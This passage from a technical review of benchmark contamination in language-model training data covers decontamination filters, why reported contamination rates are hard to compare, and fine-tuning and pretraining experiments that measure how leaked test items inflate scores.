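Each of the two measures in the second step can catch contamination that the other misses. N-grams can find a verbatim question inside a long text, where it would have little effect on the embedding, and embeddings can find a paraphrase. Only about 3% of the shortlisted pairs were severe contamination, so removing the whole shortlist would have discarded a lot of harmless data.

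The filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. Of these, 14,793 came from the SFT data and 5,878 from the RL data. They matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

NVIDIA tested the filter on contamination it had created. The team generated more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA-Diamond and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working in a computer terminal. The 13 kinds of alteration ranged from typing errors and cropping to paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions. The team then added a similar number of unrelated samples from the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and flagged only one unrelated sample.

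If real leaks resembled these alterations, the 20,671 removed samples would imply that about 3,000 to 5,500 remained. The true number could be higher, because these detection rates measure only the judge, which doesn't check leaks that the shortlist misses, and because the filter deliberately keeps milder cases. Every altered question was also derived directly from a test item, whereas most of the pairs in Olmo's data share only an algorithm or a more general task. Testing on altered questions cannot show how well the filter finds those pairs.

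*Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, screens its SFT data by looking for about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and dropping a sample if it contains at least half of any item's phrases. Its developers also checked every eight-word phrase and ran an embedding search, which matches text by meaning, but only for maths competitions and GPQA-Diamond, which they considered most prone to leaks. They read the closest matches themselves. The extra checks raised the number of removed samples from 3,529 to 4,187. The developers consider large-scale contamination very unlikely but acknowledge that some leaks may remain.

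Pretraining corpora are much larger, and developers still tend to screen them with n-grams alone. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The developers matched the pretraining data against an index of benchmark 8-grams, with a threshold of 0.85. They found that at most 0.026% of documents were affected, and they removed 88,625. They say the method does not find paraphrased or translated items.

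That limitation matters for this corpus because about 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens are synthetic, including rewritten texts and worked maths solutions. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about how many semantic duplicates the corpus contains.

### Why contamination rates are not comparable

The rates from NVIDIA (0.09%) and K2-Horizon (0.026%) don't show that the Nemotron data is more contaminated, because the two teams searched different kinds of data for different benchmarks. NVIDIA's filter can also detect paraphrases that K2-Horizon's misses, and a better filter will often produce a higher rate on the same data.

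The measured contamination rate also depends on whether it counts documents, tokens, or benchmark items. A corpus might have 10 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, and a benchmark might have 1,000 items of 30 tokens each. If each item appears in two documents of its own, 2,000 documents contain a leak. Those are 0.02% of the documents, and the leaked text is 0.0006% of the tokens, but the whole benchmark has leaked. If a single item appears in all 2,000 documents instead, the document and token rates stay the same, but only 0.1% of the benchmark has leaked.

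NVIDIA's figures show the same contrast in real data, with 0.09% of samples matching 6.0% of benchmark questions. K2-Horizon's 88,625 documents could likewise contain many different items or repeated copies of a few.

*daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a system for formal mathematics, reports that 11.55 million tokens, or 0.034% of a 33.7-billion-token midtraining corpus, came from samples that overlapped with benchmarks. Problems in ordinary language counted as matches only if the complete statement matched exactly, which keeps the number of matches low. But the count includes every token in a matching record of an agent's work, which raises the total. Counting only the tokens of the problem statements would give a much smaller percentage for the same leaks.

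False positives can account for most of what a filter removes. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a filter removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.41%) in one multilingual fine-tuning set, but no more than 1.36% of several others. *Apertus 1.5* attributes most of the high figure to false positives, which it describes as common in multilingual data. *Jais 3* gives one reason they occur in Arabic data, which is that verses from the Quran appear both in benchmarks and in thousands of ordinary documents. The most frequent shared item of this kind matched 11,485 documents.

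Similar problems occur in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. *MiST* (2026), which trains cybersecurity models, used a 13-gram filter that removed about 3.78% of its samples. This is roughly 145 times K2-Horizon's document rate, even though a 13-gram is a longer match than an 8-gram. Most of the removed samples were synthetic texts about known attack techniques and software vulnerabilities, and these texts sometimes shared standard identifiers with the benchmark prompts. The filter's index also included the benchmarks' instruction templates, which can produce harmless matches.

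Checking matches by hand can greatly change a contamination count. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a synthetic corpus of 159.6 million science and maths documents, initially had 190 matches with SQuAD, but inspection showed that all were false. The developers confirmed only 17 contaminated documents, in which the model that generated the text had repeated GSM8K or MMLU questions word for word. Including the false matches would have made the reported total about twelve times as high.

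Measured contamination rates also depend on how much of an item has to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* searches the output of base models for test items and reports separate rates for matches with the question alone, the question and its additional fields, and the full item with its answer. The paper notes that even a rate of zero does not prove that the training data was clean.

A fair comparison would require running the same filter with the same benchmarks on both corpora. Developers could make their separate reports more useful by giving the share of each benchmark that matched, the number of copies per item and how often the answer appeared. They could also test their filters on altered items, as NVIDIA did, because readers could interpret a reported 0.026% much better if they knew what share of paraphrases the filter missed.

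## Simulating contamination by fine-tuning

Even an accurate count of leaked test items does not show how much they raised a model's score. To measure that, researchers need two versions of the model that differ only in whether they were trained on the items. The way to get them that takes the least compute is to fine-tune a finished model on test items.

### Seen items, unseen items and a clean run

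In the full version of the experiment, researchers randomly split a benchmark in half. They put one half (the seen items) into the fine-tuning data and hold back the other (the unseen items). For the clean run, they fine-tune a second copy of the model on data without any test items. Then they test both copies on both halves.

Let S and U be the contaminated model's scores on the seen and unseen items, and S₀ and U₀ the clean model's scores. Then

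practice effect = U − U₀,

item effect = (S − S₀) − (U − U₀).

Suppose the clean model scores 60% on both halves of a set of school maths problems. The contaminated model scores 85% on the half it trained on, which includes the baker question, and 70% on the other half. It gained 10 points on problems it never trained on, probably through practice on similar problems. The other 15 points of its 25-point gain on the trained half depend on having seen those particular problems.

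The division is only approximate, because items in one benchmark can resemble each other. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* gives two GSM8K problems about family ages that differ in little more than names and numbers. If a random split separates such a pair, the model has trained on a near semantic duplicate of an unseen item.

The main advantage of this design is that it takes little compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two to three hours on eight GPUs for each run of their main experiments, a tiny fraction of what pretraining a model takes. The researchers also know exactly which items they added and how often. They can use models with undisclosed training data, since any earlier exposure affects both copies, although training on an item again has little effect if the model already answers it correctly.

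Few studies include every part of the design. Researchers need a clean run to separate the effect of the test items from that of fine-tuning in general, and unseen items to separate memorization from improvement through practice.

### How the settings change the result

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show that the results of simulated contamination depend heavily on the training settings. They analysed 74 versions of Llama-2-7B that another team had fine-tuned, each on one of four benchmarks. For each version, they measured how much better it did on the original items than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for the model before fine-tuning. This corrects for some paraphrases being harder than the originals. On HellaSwag, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases.

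The table gives the average for 42 of these models.

| Fine-tuning data and settings | Models | Extra accuracy on the original wording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training split only | 2 | −1.2 |
| Test items, one epoch | 8 | 6.2 |
| Test items, learning rate 0.00001 | 8 | 11.4 |
| Test items, default settings | 8 | 18.7 |
| Test items, learning rate 0.0001 | 8 | 22.6 |
| Paraphrased test items | 8 | −9.1 |

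An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate sets the size of each change to the model's weights. Training for one epoch produced a third of the default effect, and raising the learning rate tenfold doubled it. Results also varied widely between models with the same settings, with standard deviations of 7 to 16 points for the test-item runs.

These figures understate score inflation because they leave out any gain that carries over to the paraphrases. The problem is clearest in the last row, where models trained on paraphrases did relatively worse on the original wording, so this measure missed their contamination. Xiao and Cheng could detect it only by comparing the paraphrases with newly written items, which revealed a gap of 33.4 points.

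The form of the answers in the training data also matters. A model can train on the baker question with just "89" or with a full worked solution, which can teach a method that helps with other questions. Researchers also choose which words the model learns to predict. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of both the questions and the answers, but in some of their runs, Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model to predict only the answers.

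Another choice is whether to update all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing each weight matrix W and learning a small correction,

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. Spiesberger and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32 in their main experiments. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, this leaves 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. They argue that the restriction applies equally to all the runs they compare, but acknowledge that full fine-tuning could produce effects of a different size.

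### Early experiments

In an early study from 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that reworded test items can greatly inflate scores. They had a strong model such as GPT-4 reword each item, ran a contamination detector on the result, and repeated both steps until the detector found no match. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the reworded test sets.

After training on reworded test items, the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama, at the same size, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Yang and colleagues described the results on all three benchmarks as on a par with GPT-4. Training on the original items gave 100% on GSM8K and HumanEval, so rewording weakened the effect without removing it. Translating the HumanEval solutions into C weakened it much more, and CodeLlama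 reached only 48.2%.

This experiment shows what heavy exposure can do, but it doesn't estimate the effect of an accidental leak. The MMLU models trained on the reworded test set for 16 epochs. Because every test item was in the training data, we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from memory and how much from practice. The comparison on MMLU and GSM8K was also uneven, because the original models were given five solved examples before each question and the fine-tuned models were given none. That difference is unlikely to explain gains of 31 and 67 points, but it makes their exact size uncertain.

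Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, used a much larger model, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, and a lighter recipe. They fine-tuned all its weights for three epochs. The training data included all of their MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard test items, a quarter of HumanEval, half of the ARC-Challenge and DROP training splits, and a quarter of the GSM8K training split. They replaced the original answers with step-by-step solutions written by the model, some of which were probably wrong.

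They were testing five contamination detectors, so they did not report how much the benchmark scores rose. None reliably tracked the share of leaked items. One of them, Min-K%, is based on the probabilities a model gives to the least likely tokens in a text. Its value fell from 7.87 to 6.12 on GSM8K's training split and from 7.88 to 6.23 on the test split, which the model had not trained on. Fine-tuning had changed the model's response to both splits, whether or not their items had leaked.

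### Ten models and two recipes

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested whether rewriting a leaked benchmark makes its scores trustworthy again. They contaminated ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters with each of five benchmarks. To find models that were clean at the start, they ran three detectors on 14 candidates and kept the ten that passed. But Samuel and colleagues had found two of these detectors unreliable after fine-tuning, so passing is weak evidence that a model was clean. Of the five benchmarks, RepliQA is the one the models are least likely to have seen already, because it was new and asks about invented people and places.

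The team fine-tuned all the weights of each model with two recipes. For mild contamination, they repeated the benchmark three times, mixed it with 20,000 examples from the instruction dataset OpenOrca, and trained for one epoch. For intensive contamination, they trained for three epochs on the benchmark alone. Both recipes show the model each item three times, so they differ mainly in whether other text is mixed in.

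The mild recipe was meant to imitate accidental contamination in pretraining, but test items made up 11% to 17% of its training examples, since the benchmarks had between 817 and 1,319 items. An accidental leak would make up a far smaller share of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

The table gives the average rise in accuracy across the ten models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets, in percentage points.

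| Benchmark | Mild | Intensive |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.2 (0.9–9.6) | 11.2 (2.2–40.4) |
| MMLU | 6.9 (2.3–15.6) | 8.8 (4.2–18.8) |
| TruthfulQA | 18.1 (4.2–30.2) | 29.6 (13.1–53.5) |
| GSM8K | 11.5 (0.8–37.1) | 17.7 (3.3–54.7) |
| RepliQA | 26.5 (0.8–83.1) | 38.4 (1.9–92.9) |

The effect of simulated contamination can depend more on the model than on the fine-tuning recipe. With mild contamination, Yi-1.5-34B gained 83.1 points on RepliQA and Falcon3-10B gained 0.8, although both had seen every question and answer three times. Testing a single model is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a given amount of contamination inflates scores.

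Sun and colleagues compared each contaminated model with the original but did not include a clean run on OpenOrca alone, so some of the rise under the mild recipe could come from the 20,000 other examples. Their check on general ability suggests that these examples did change the models. On 5,000 examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca, Falcon3-10B's perplexity fell from 7.37 to between 4.38 and 5.51 after the mild runs, which means it predicted this kind of text much better.

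Sun and colleagues checked perplexity to rule out serious damage from fine-tuning. They conclude that perplexity stayed largely unchanged and that the models kept their general ability. That is reasonable for most of the 100 contaminated models, but there are clear exceptions. After intensive contamination, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 9.23 to 12.89 with GSM8K and to 15.06 with RepliQA. A model's benchmark score can also rise while it gets worse on individual questions. Vicuna-7B gained 37.1 points on GSM8K under the mild recipe, yet it got wrong 22% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

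Rewriting the benchmark often failed to remove the advantage from contamination. Mild contamination changed whether a model's answer was right on 29% of the original RepliQA questions. The figure was also 29% when the questions had been translated into Chinese and back, but only 3% when they stayed in Chinese. None of the 16 methods that keep a question's meaning was significantly better across all the benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. Four methods that write new questions based on the old ones were significantly better on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the only benchmarks they were tested on. But these methods also changed whether a clean model answered correctly on roughly a quarter to a third of the questions, so the new versions may not test the same thing. The Chinese result suggests that the effect of a few exposures in one language need not carry over to another, whereas the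 effect of heavy training on translated items did in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

A smaller experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) did include a clean run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every benchmark. The 10.8-point difference is good evidence that the test items, which made up 27% of the contaminated data, inflated the score. But no test items were held out of training, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from memorization.

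### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues held back half of each benchmark. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on exact copies of the other half, on semantic duplicates of it, or on texts from Olmo's training data that were close to the test items but did not duplicate them. Training ran for six epochs on MuSR and ten on ZebraLogic and MBPP.

They made the semantic duplicates in a different way for each benchmark:

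- For MuSR, they reused the logic tree behind each murder mystery and generated a new story from it. In the loosest version, they also replaced all the clues about the innocent suspect.
- For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped categories, such as colours for shapes.
- For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote different Python solutions, which had to pass the benchmark's own tests.

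They also tested each model on a related benchmark as a control. If training on some items of a benchmark improves performance on its other items but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation. The controls were True Detective (another set of mysteries) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark and training text | Seen | Unseen | Control |
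|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: new story, same logic tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR: new story, new clues about the innocent suspect | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR: similar texts from SFT data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
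| ZebraLogic: reworded, shuffled and swapped | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic: similar texts from SFT data | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP: similar texts from SFT data | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, fine-tuning on each kind of duplicate raised scores by about 20 points, almost equally on seen and unseen mysteries. Memory of particular items therefore explains very little of the gain. The model had learned something useful for murder mysteries in general, or at least for those this generator produces.

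The answers probably contributed a lot. Olmo 3 Instruct isn't a reasoning model, and Spiesberger and colleagues trained it on step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. In shorter runs with GPT-4.1 mini (84.0%) as the teacher, the model scored 4 to 5 points lower. Both times it scored a few points below its teacher, as one would expect if it had learned its teacher's way of solving these mysteries.

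ZebraLogic provides little evidence that semantic duplicates inflate scores. Rewording alone had almost no effect, and combining all three changes lowered scores by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to a growing mismatch between the test and the altered puzzles and solutions. Fine-tuning on similar puzzles from the corpus lowered accuracy even more, by 14 points. If fine-tuning can lower accuracy this much without any leaked items, the original model is a poor substitute for one fine-tuned on uncontaminated data. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were also already in Olmo's RL data.

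The difference between exact and semantic duplicates is clearest on MBPP. Exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on seen tasks but only 2.4 on unseen ones, a pattern typical of memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 8.7 points on seen tasks and 7.2 on unseen ones. But each half has only about 210 tasks, with standard errors of around 3.4 points, so the rise on unseen tasks could be partly chance.

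Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates also raised the score on the HumanEval control by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, which is the opposite of shallow generalisation. The training texts included several correct solutions to each task, with a comment explaining each line, and training on them could easily make a model better at writing simple Python functions.

The case for shallow generalisation therefore rests mainly on MuSR, where the control, True Detective, was too hard. Olmo scored 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%. A model could get better at solving mysteries and still fail a test so far beyond its ability. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend controls on which a model scores well above chance.

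### The runs at a "natural" dose

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to reproduce the amount of contamination a real model might encounter. They fine-tuned three base models for ten epochs on 10,000 examples from Olmo's SFT data. For the contaminated runs, they replaced 500 of these examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. They also made a version with four exact copies of each mystery and a clean version.

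The table compares the contaminated models with the clean ones after the tenth epoch, in percentage points. It splits the gain on seen items using the formulas above, so the first two numerical columns differ by the item effect.

| Model | Duplicates | Gain on seen items | Gain on unseen items | Item effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Semantic | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Exact | 23.0 | 0.2 | 22.8 |
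| Qwen3 8B | Semantic | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Exact | 38.8 | 6.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Semantic | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Exact | 37.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 |

Exact copies mainly taught the models those particular items. Both Qwen models got at least 99% of the seen mysteries right. Semantic duplicates had a much smaller effect on seen items, but at least two-thirds of that effect also appeared on unseen ones. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that semantic duplicates at a natural rate inflate scores on held-back items by 10 to 11 points.

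The gains on unseen items were statistically significant for all three models (p = 0.037 for Olmo and p < 0.01 for the other two). These tests compare two trained models question by question, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training. The contaminated Qwen3 model also improved modestly on True Detective, so the gain was not always confined to MuSR.

### How realistic was the dose?

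The experiment is more realistic than most because it used real SFT data, training settings modelled on Olmo's own, a clean run and unseen items. But the team took the rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples from MBPP and applied it to MuSR. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the best available estimate of its natural rate is zero. They chose MuSR so that the only duplicates in the training data would be the ones they added, which makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic.

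The rate applies to each item separately, so the duplicates of all 125 seen mysteries made up 5% of the training data. This total matters more for the main result than the per-item rate, because the unseen mysteries had no duplicates and could benefit only from training on the seen ones. The experiment therefore shows that devoting 5% of a small fine-tuning set to one type of puzzle improves performance on that type. The result would carry over directly to a real SFT set only if such puzzles made up a comparable share of it.

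Training for ten epochs increased the exposure further. Each seen mystery had four duplicates, so the model encountered a version of it 40 times. Samuel and colleagues put the usual length of fine-tuning at one to three epochs, which would mean 4 to 12 encounters. After five epochs, or 20 encounters, Olmo had gained nothing on unseen items: the contaminated model scored 56.5% and the clean one 57.4%. By then Qwen3 had gained 5.2 points and Qwen3.5 12.6, so the effect can appear earlier in some models.

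More than half of Olmo's final 11.4-point gap came from a decline in the clean model. Between the fifth and tenth epochs, its score on unseen items fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, while the contaminated model's rose from 56.5% to 62.4%. Long training can make a model forget, and a developer would probably have kept the earlier clean version. The contaminated model scored 5.0 points higher than that version. The Qwen results do not have this problem, because both clean models improved with training.

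The size of the effect also differs between versions of the study. The abstract of *soft contamination* gives a gain of 13 to 19 points on held-back items in the realistic runs, while the other version gives 10 to 11. Both versions used the same three model families, so the estimate seems to depend on details of the training or analysis.

The synthetic duplicates were also unusually close to the test in style, since the team made them with the benchmark's own logic trees and story prompts. Natural duplicates, such as a list-flattening function on a programming site, can look quite different from the test item. The main experiments included similar texts to check whether related material would help as much, but this check was weak for MuSR because even the closest texts in Olmo's data contained no comparable mysteries. A better check would be to train on new mysteries generated by the same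 program from logic trees that appear nowhere in the benchmark. If this raised scores on the unseen half by the same 10 to 11 points, the gain would come from practice with the puzzle type and would not require leaked items.

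## Simulating contamination by planting items in pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments train a model on many test items close together, at the end of its training. A question that leaks into a web corpus is one short text among billions, and training may continue for a trillion tokens after the model sees it. Researchers plant test items in the pretraining data to find out whether such a question still affects the model's score.

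### Random insertion at known counts

The usual design appears in the work of Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and divided them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. One group of 10,000 questions stayed out of the training data. The team inserted every question in the other groups, with its correct answer, 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random positions among ordinary web documents. (The paper gives 36 instead of 32 in one place.) If A₀ is the model's accuracy on the group it never trained on and Aₖ its accuracy on the group with k copies, then

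effect of k copies = Aₖ − A₀.

If the baker question belonged to the four-copy group, it would appear four times in the pretraining data, perhaps billions of tokens apart. Researchers can test every copy count in a single training run, which matters because pretraining is expensive.

The subtraction is valid only if training on one question does not help with another. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks they used. For example, two questions in PIQA, a test of practical common sense, ask how to close a cabinet, and the answers are "push the door shut" and "shut the door". The team used fuzzy text matching to remove such pairs, which eliminated 89% of the questions in Social IQa. They then compared a heavily contaminated model with a clean one on 10,000 questions that neither had trained on. The contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, so training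 on other questions gave almost no benefit, and nearly all the inflation came from training on the tested questions themselves. Fine-tuning on MuSR mysteries had produced the opposite result.

Planting items during continued pretraining takes less compute than training a model from scratch. Researchers take a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, plant the items in the next stretch of data, and resume training. This can still require a lot of compute. One such run by Bordt and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model, took six weeks on four GPUs. If training stops soon after the items appear, the result overstates the effect of an early leak, because the model has had no time to forget them.

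### The first experiments

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT, an early language model that learns to fill in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled film-review sentences from the SST-5 benchmark. They planted 1,000 of the benchmark's test sentences and held back another 1,000. They then fine-tuned the model on SST-5's training sentences, as was standard for BERT.

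They measured memorisation as the model's advantage on planted sentences when it filled in a masked label straight after pretraining, and exploitation as its advantage on the same sentences in the actual task after fine-tuning. With 200 copies in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points, but exploitation was below 1. A model can therefore retain a trace of a test item that barely improves its score.

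These doses were very high. If a review sentence has about 20 tokens, 200 copies of each of the 1,000 planted test sentences come to 4 million tokens, or one planted token for every 15 tokens of Wikipedia.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) pretrained versions of GPT-2 small, which predicts the next token as current models do. One version's training data included only the texts of the test items, while another's included the texts followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. Scores rose significantly when the answers were included, according to the summary in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). This difference matters because some pages in real corpora repeat a test question without its answer.

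In their GPT-2 experiments with altered test sets, Palavalli and colleagues trained a control model on other examples from the same dataset instead of the test items. On SAMSum, which asks for summaries of chat conversations, models scored 25.8 out of 100 for overlap with a reference summary without any extra data, 26.4 with other examples and 27.0 with verbatim test items. About half of the small gain was therefore possible without leaked test items.

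On SQuAD, leaked test items raised scores more than comparable data from outside the test set, whether they were verbatim, scattered among web text, or had answers rewritten by GPT-3.5. Turning the questions into multiple choice weakened the benefit, and leaving out the passage removed it. Leaked summaries without their source conversations or articles did not help either. The format of the leaked data therefore mattered a good deal, at least for a small model that trained on it just before fine-tuning.

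### Model size, copies and training length

Bordt and colleagues tested how the effect changes with scale by training models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web text. They measured training length in Chinchilla multiples. One multiple is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended in the 2022 Chinchilla paper, so a model with 1 billion parameters reaches one multiple after 20 billion tokens and ten after 200 billion.

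The table gives accuracy, in per cent, after one multiple.

| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Planting four copies of each question raised the 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by more than 15 points. Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, even though the planted text would make up only about 0.003% of the training data. They did not measure this directly in the main runs, and in preliminary tests one copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, about the size of the statistical error.

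Larger models gained more from the same exposure. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, planting four copies of each question added 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. Longer training shrank the gain. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, but at 15 times that number, the difference from the unplanted questions was within the margin of error.

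Training for fifteen multiples is not unusual. OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, trained for about 17.5, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would reach 42. On this evidence, a dozen verbatim copies scattered through a long training run might have no detectable effect on the score. However, it comes from a very small model, and larger models gained more from each copy.

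### Forgetting

To see why long training reduced the effect, Bordt and colleagues planted all the copies between the first and second multiples of a run, then tracked the model. After one more multiple of clean data, every planted group still had an advantage. After five more, none did, not even the questions with 144 copies.

This required new text. When the team replaced the later data with repeats of the same 100 million tokens, the model's advantage in predicting the planted questions fell at first but then levelled off above zero.

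To save compute, they also started from an OLMo-7B checkpoint and inserted four copies of every question from four benchmarks, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued with ordinary data for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had gone, leaving about 2 points. Scores on ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, no longer differed significantly from the originals, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still about 2 points higher. A 1-billion-parameter model lost 96% of a 15-point gain in 1% of its remaining training. The two forgetting curves matched closely when the team scaled the token counts by the ratio of parameters, which suggests that a model six times as large needs about six times as much new text to forget an item.

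Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ the weight-decay setting, the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ has shrunk by step t₂ to the fraction

w = (1 − γₜ₁₊₁λ)(1 − γₜ₁₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜ₂λ) ≈ exp(−λ Σγᵢ).

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps and 0.25% after 200,000. The original text's influence could last longer than the update itself, because an early update also affects what the model learns from later data. But in the four settings that Bordt and colleagues compared, the model forgot planted questions faster than w fell. It also forgot them without weight decay, so other updates must overwrite some of what it learned.

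The formula uses only the training settings, so the team could make rough estimates for models they could not afford to train. They calculate that the direct contribution of the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had vanished by the end, as had that of the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's, if its developers used a weight decay of 0.1. The same reasoning is much less reassuring about leaks in midtraining, because little pretraining remains after that.

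### A partial replication at seven multiples

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination experiment in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. To save money, they ran nine other experiments in the same training run, on subjects such as data poisoning and watermarks. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the data. Tests on a checkpoint showed no sign that the experiments interfered with each other.

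Four copies of a question now added about 1 point, compared with more than 15 for a model of similar size after one multiple. But 144 copies still added 19 points, which qualifies the 2025 paper's claim that a model can forget even 144 copies. In that experiment, the copies were packed into an early stretch of training and followed by five multiples of clean text. When copies keep arriving throughout the run, each one reinforces the question before the model has forgotten it. Real duplicates are scattered over thousands of shuffled web pages, so they are more likely to arrive throughout the run.

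The replication has an author and most of its design in common with the original, so it mainly shows that the result holds in a different model with different data. In the replication, the effect also kept growing with model size, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

Bordt and Pawelczyk found a practice effect in short continued-pretraining runs where planted text made up about 1% of the data. Training on ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. In the full run, where contamination made up about 0.05% of the tokens, the model scored 55.2% on 10,000 held-back questions, compared with 55.5% for the original model, which was trained without any experiments. The practice effects in the fine-tuning studies may therefore be due in large part to the large share of test-like text in their data.

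### Up to 3,162 copies of MATH

Schaeffer and colleagues studied a test that requires a written solution rather than a choice among a few options. They planted all 5,000 MATH test problems, with their solutions, in the pretraining data and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and their training data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. Each model was trained on the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for its size, regardless of the number of copies, so each added copy displaced ordinary text.

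Accuracy stayed close to zero up to about 10 copies of the test set, then jumped to near 100% at around 100. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and 21% of the smallest model's. At the top of the range, 3,162 copies made up almost two-thirds of the largest model's training data. Nobody would expect an accidental leak to account for such large shares.

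The gains depended on the exact text. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of a clean model, 0.04% or less, even after training on 316 copies. This shows that the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems, but not that reworded leaks are harmless. The models trained on the original problems and were tested on reworded ones, whereas a model exposed to semantic duplicates trains on reworded text and is tested on the originals. A model with 344 million parameters also has almost no ability to solve competition problems, so the training had little reasoning ability to strengthen.

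Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when the model gives the reference solution a higher probability. For each number of copies R, they fitted

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the computation used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and E is the estimated loss that would remain after unlimited training of this kind. They call it the irreducible error. It was 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 with 316 copies.

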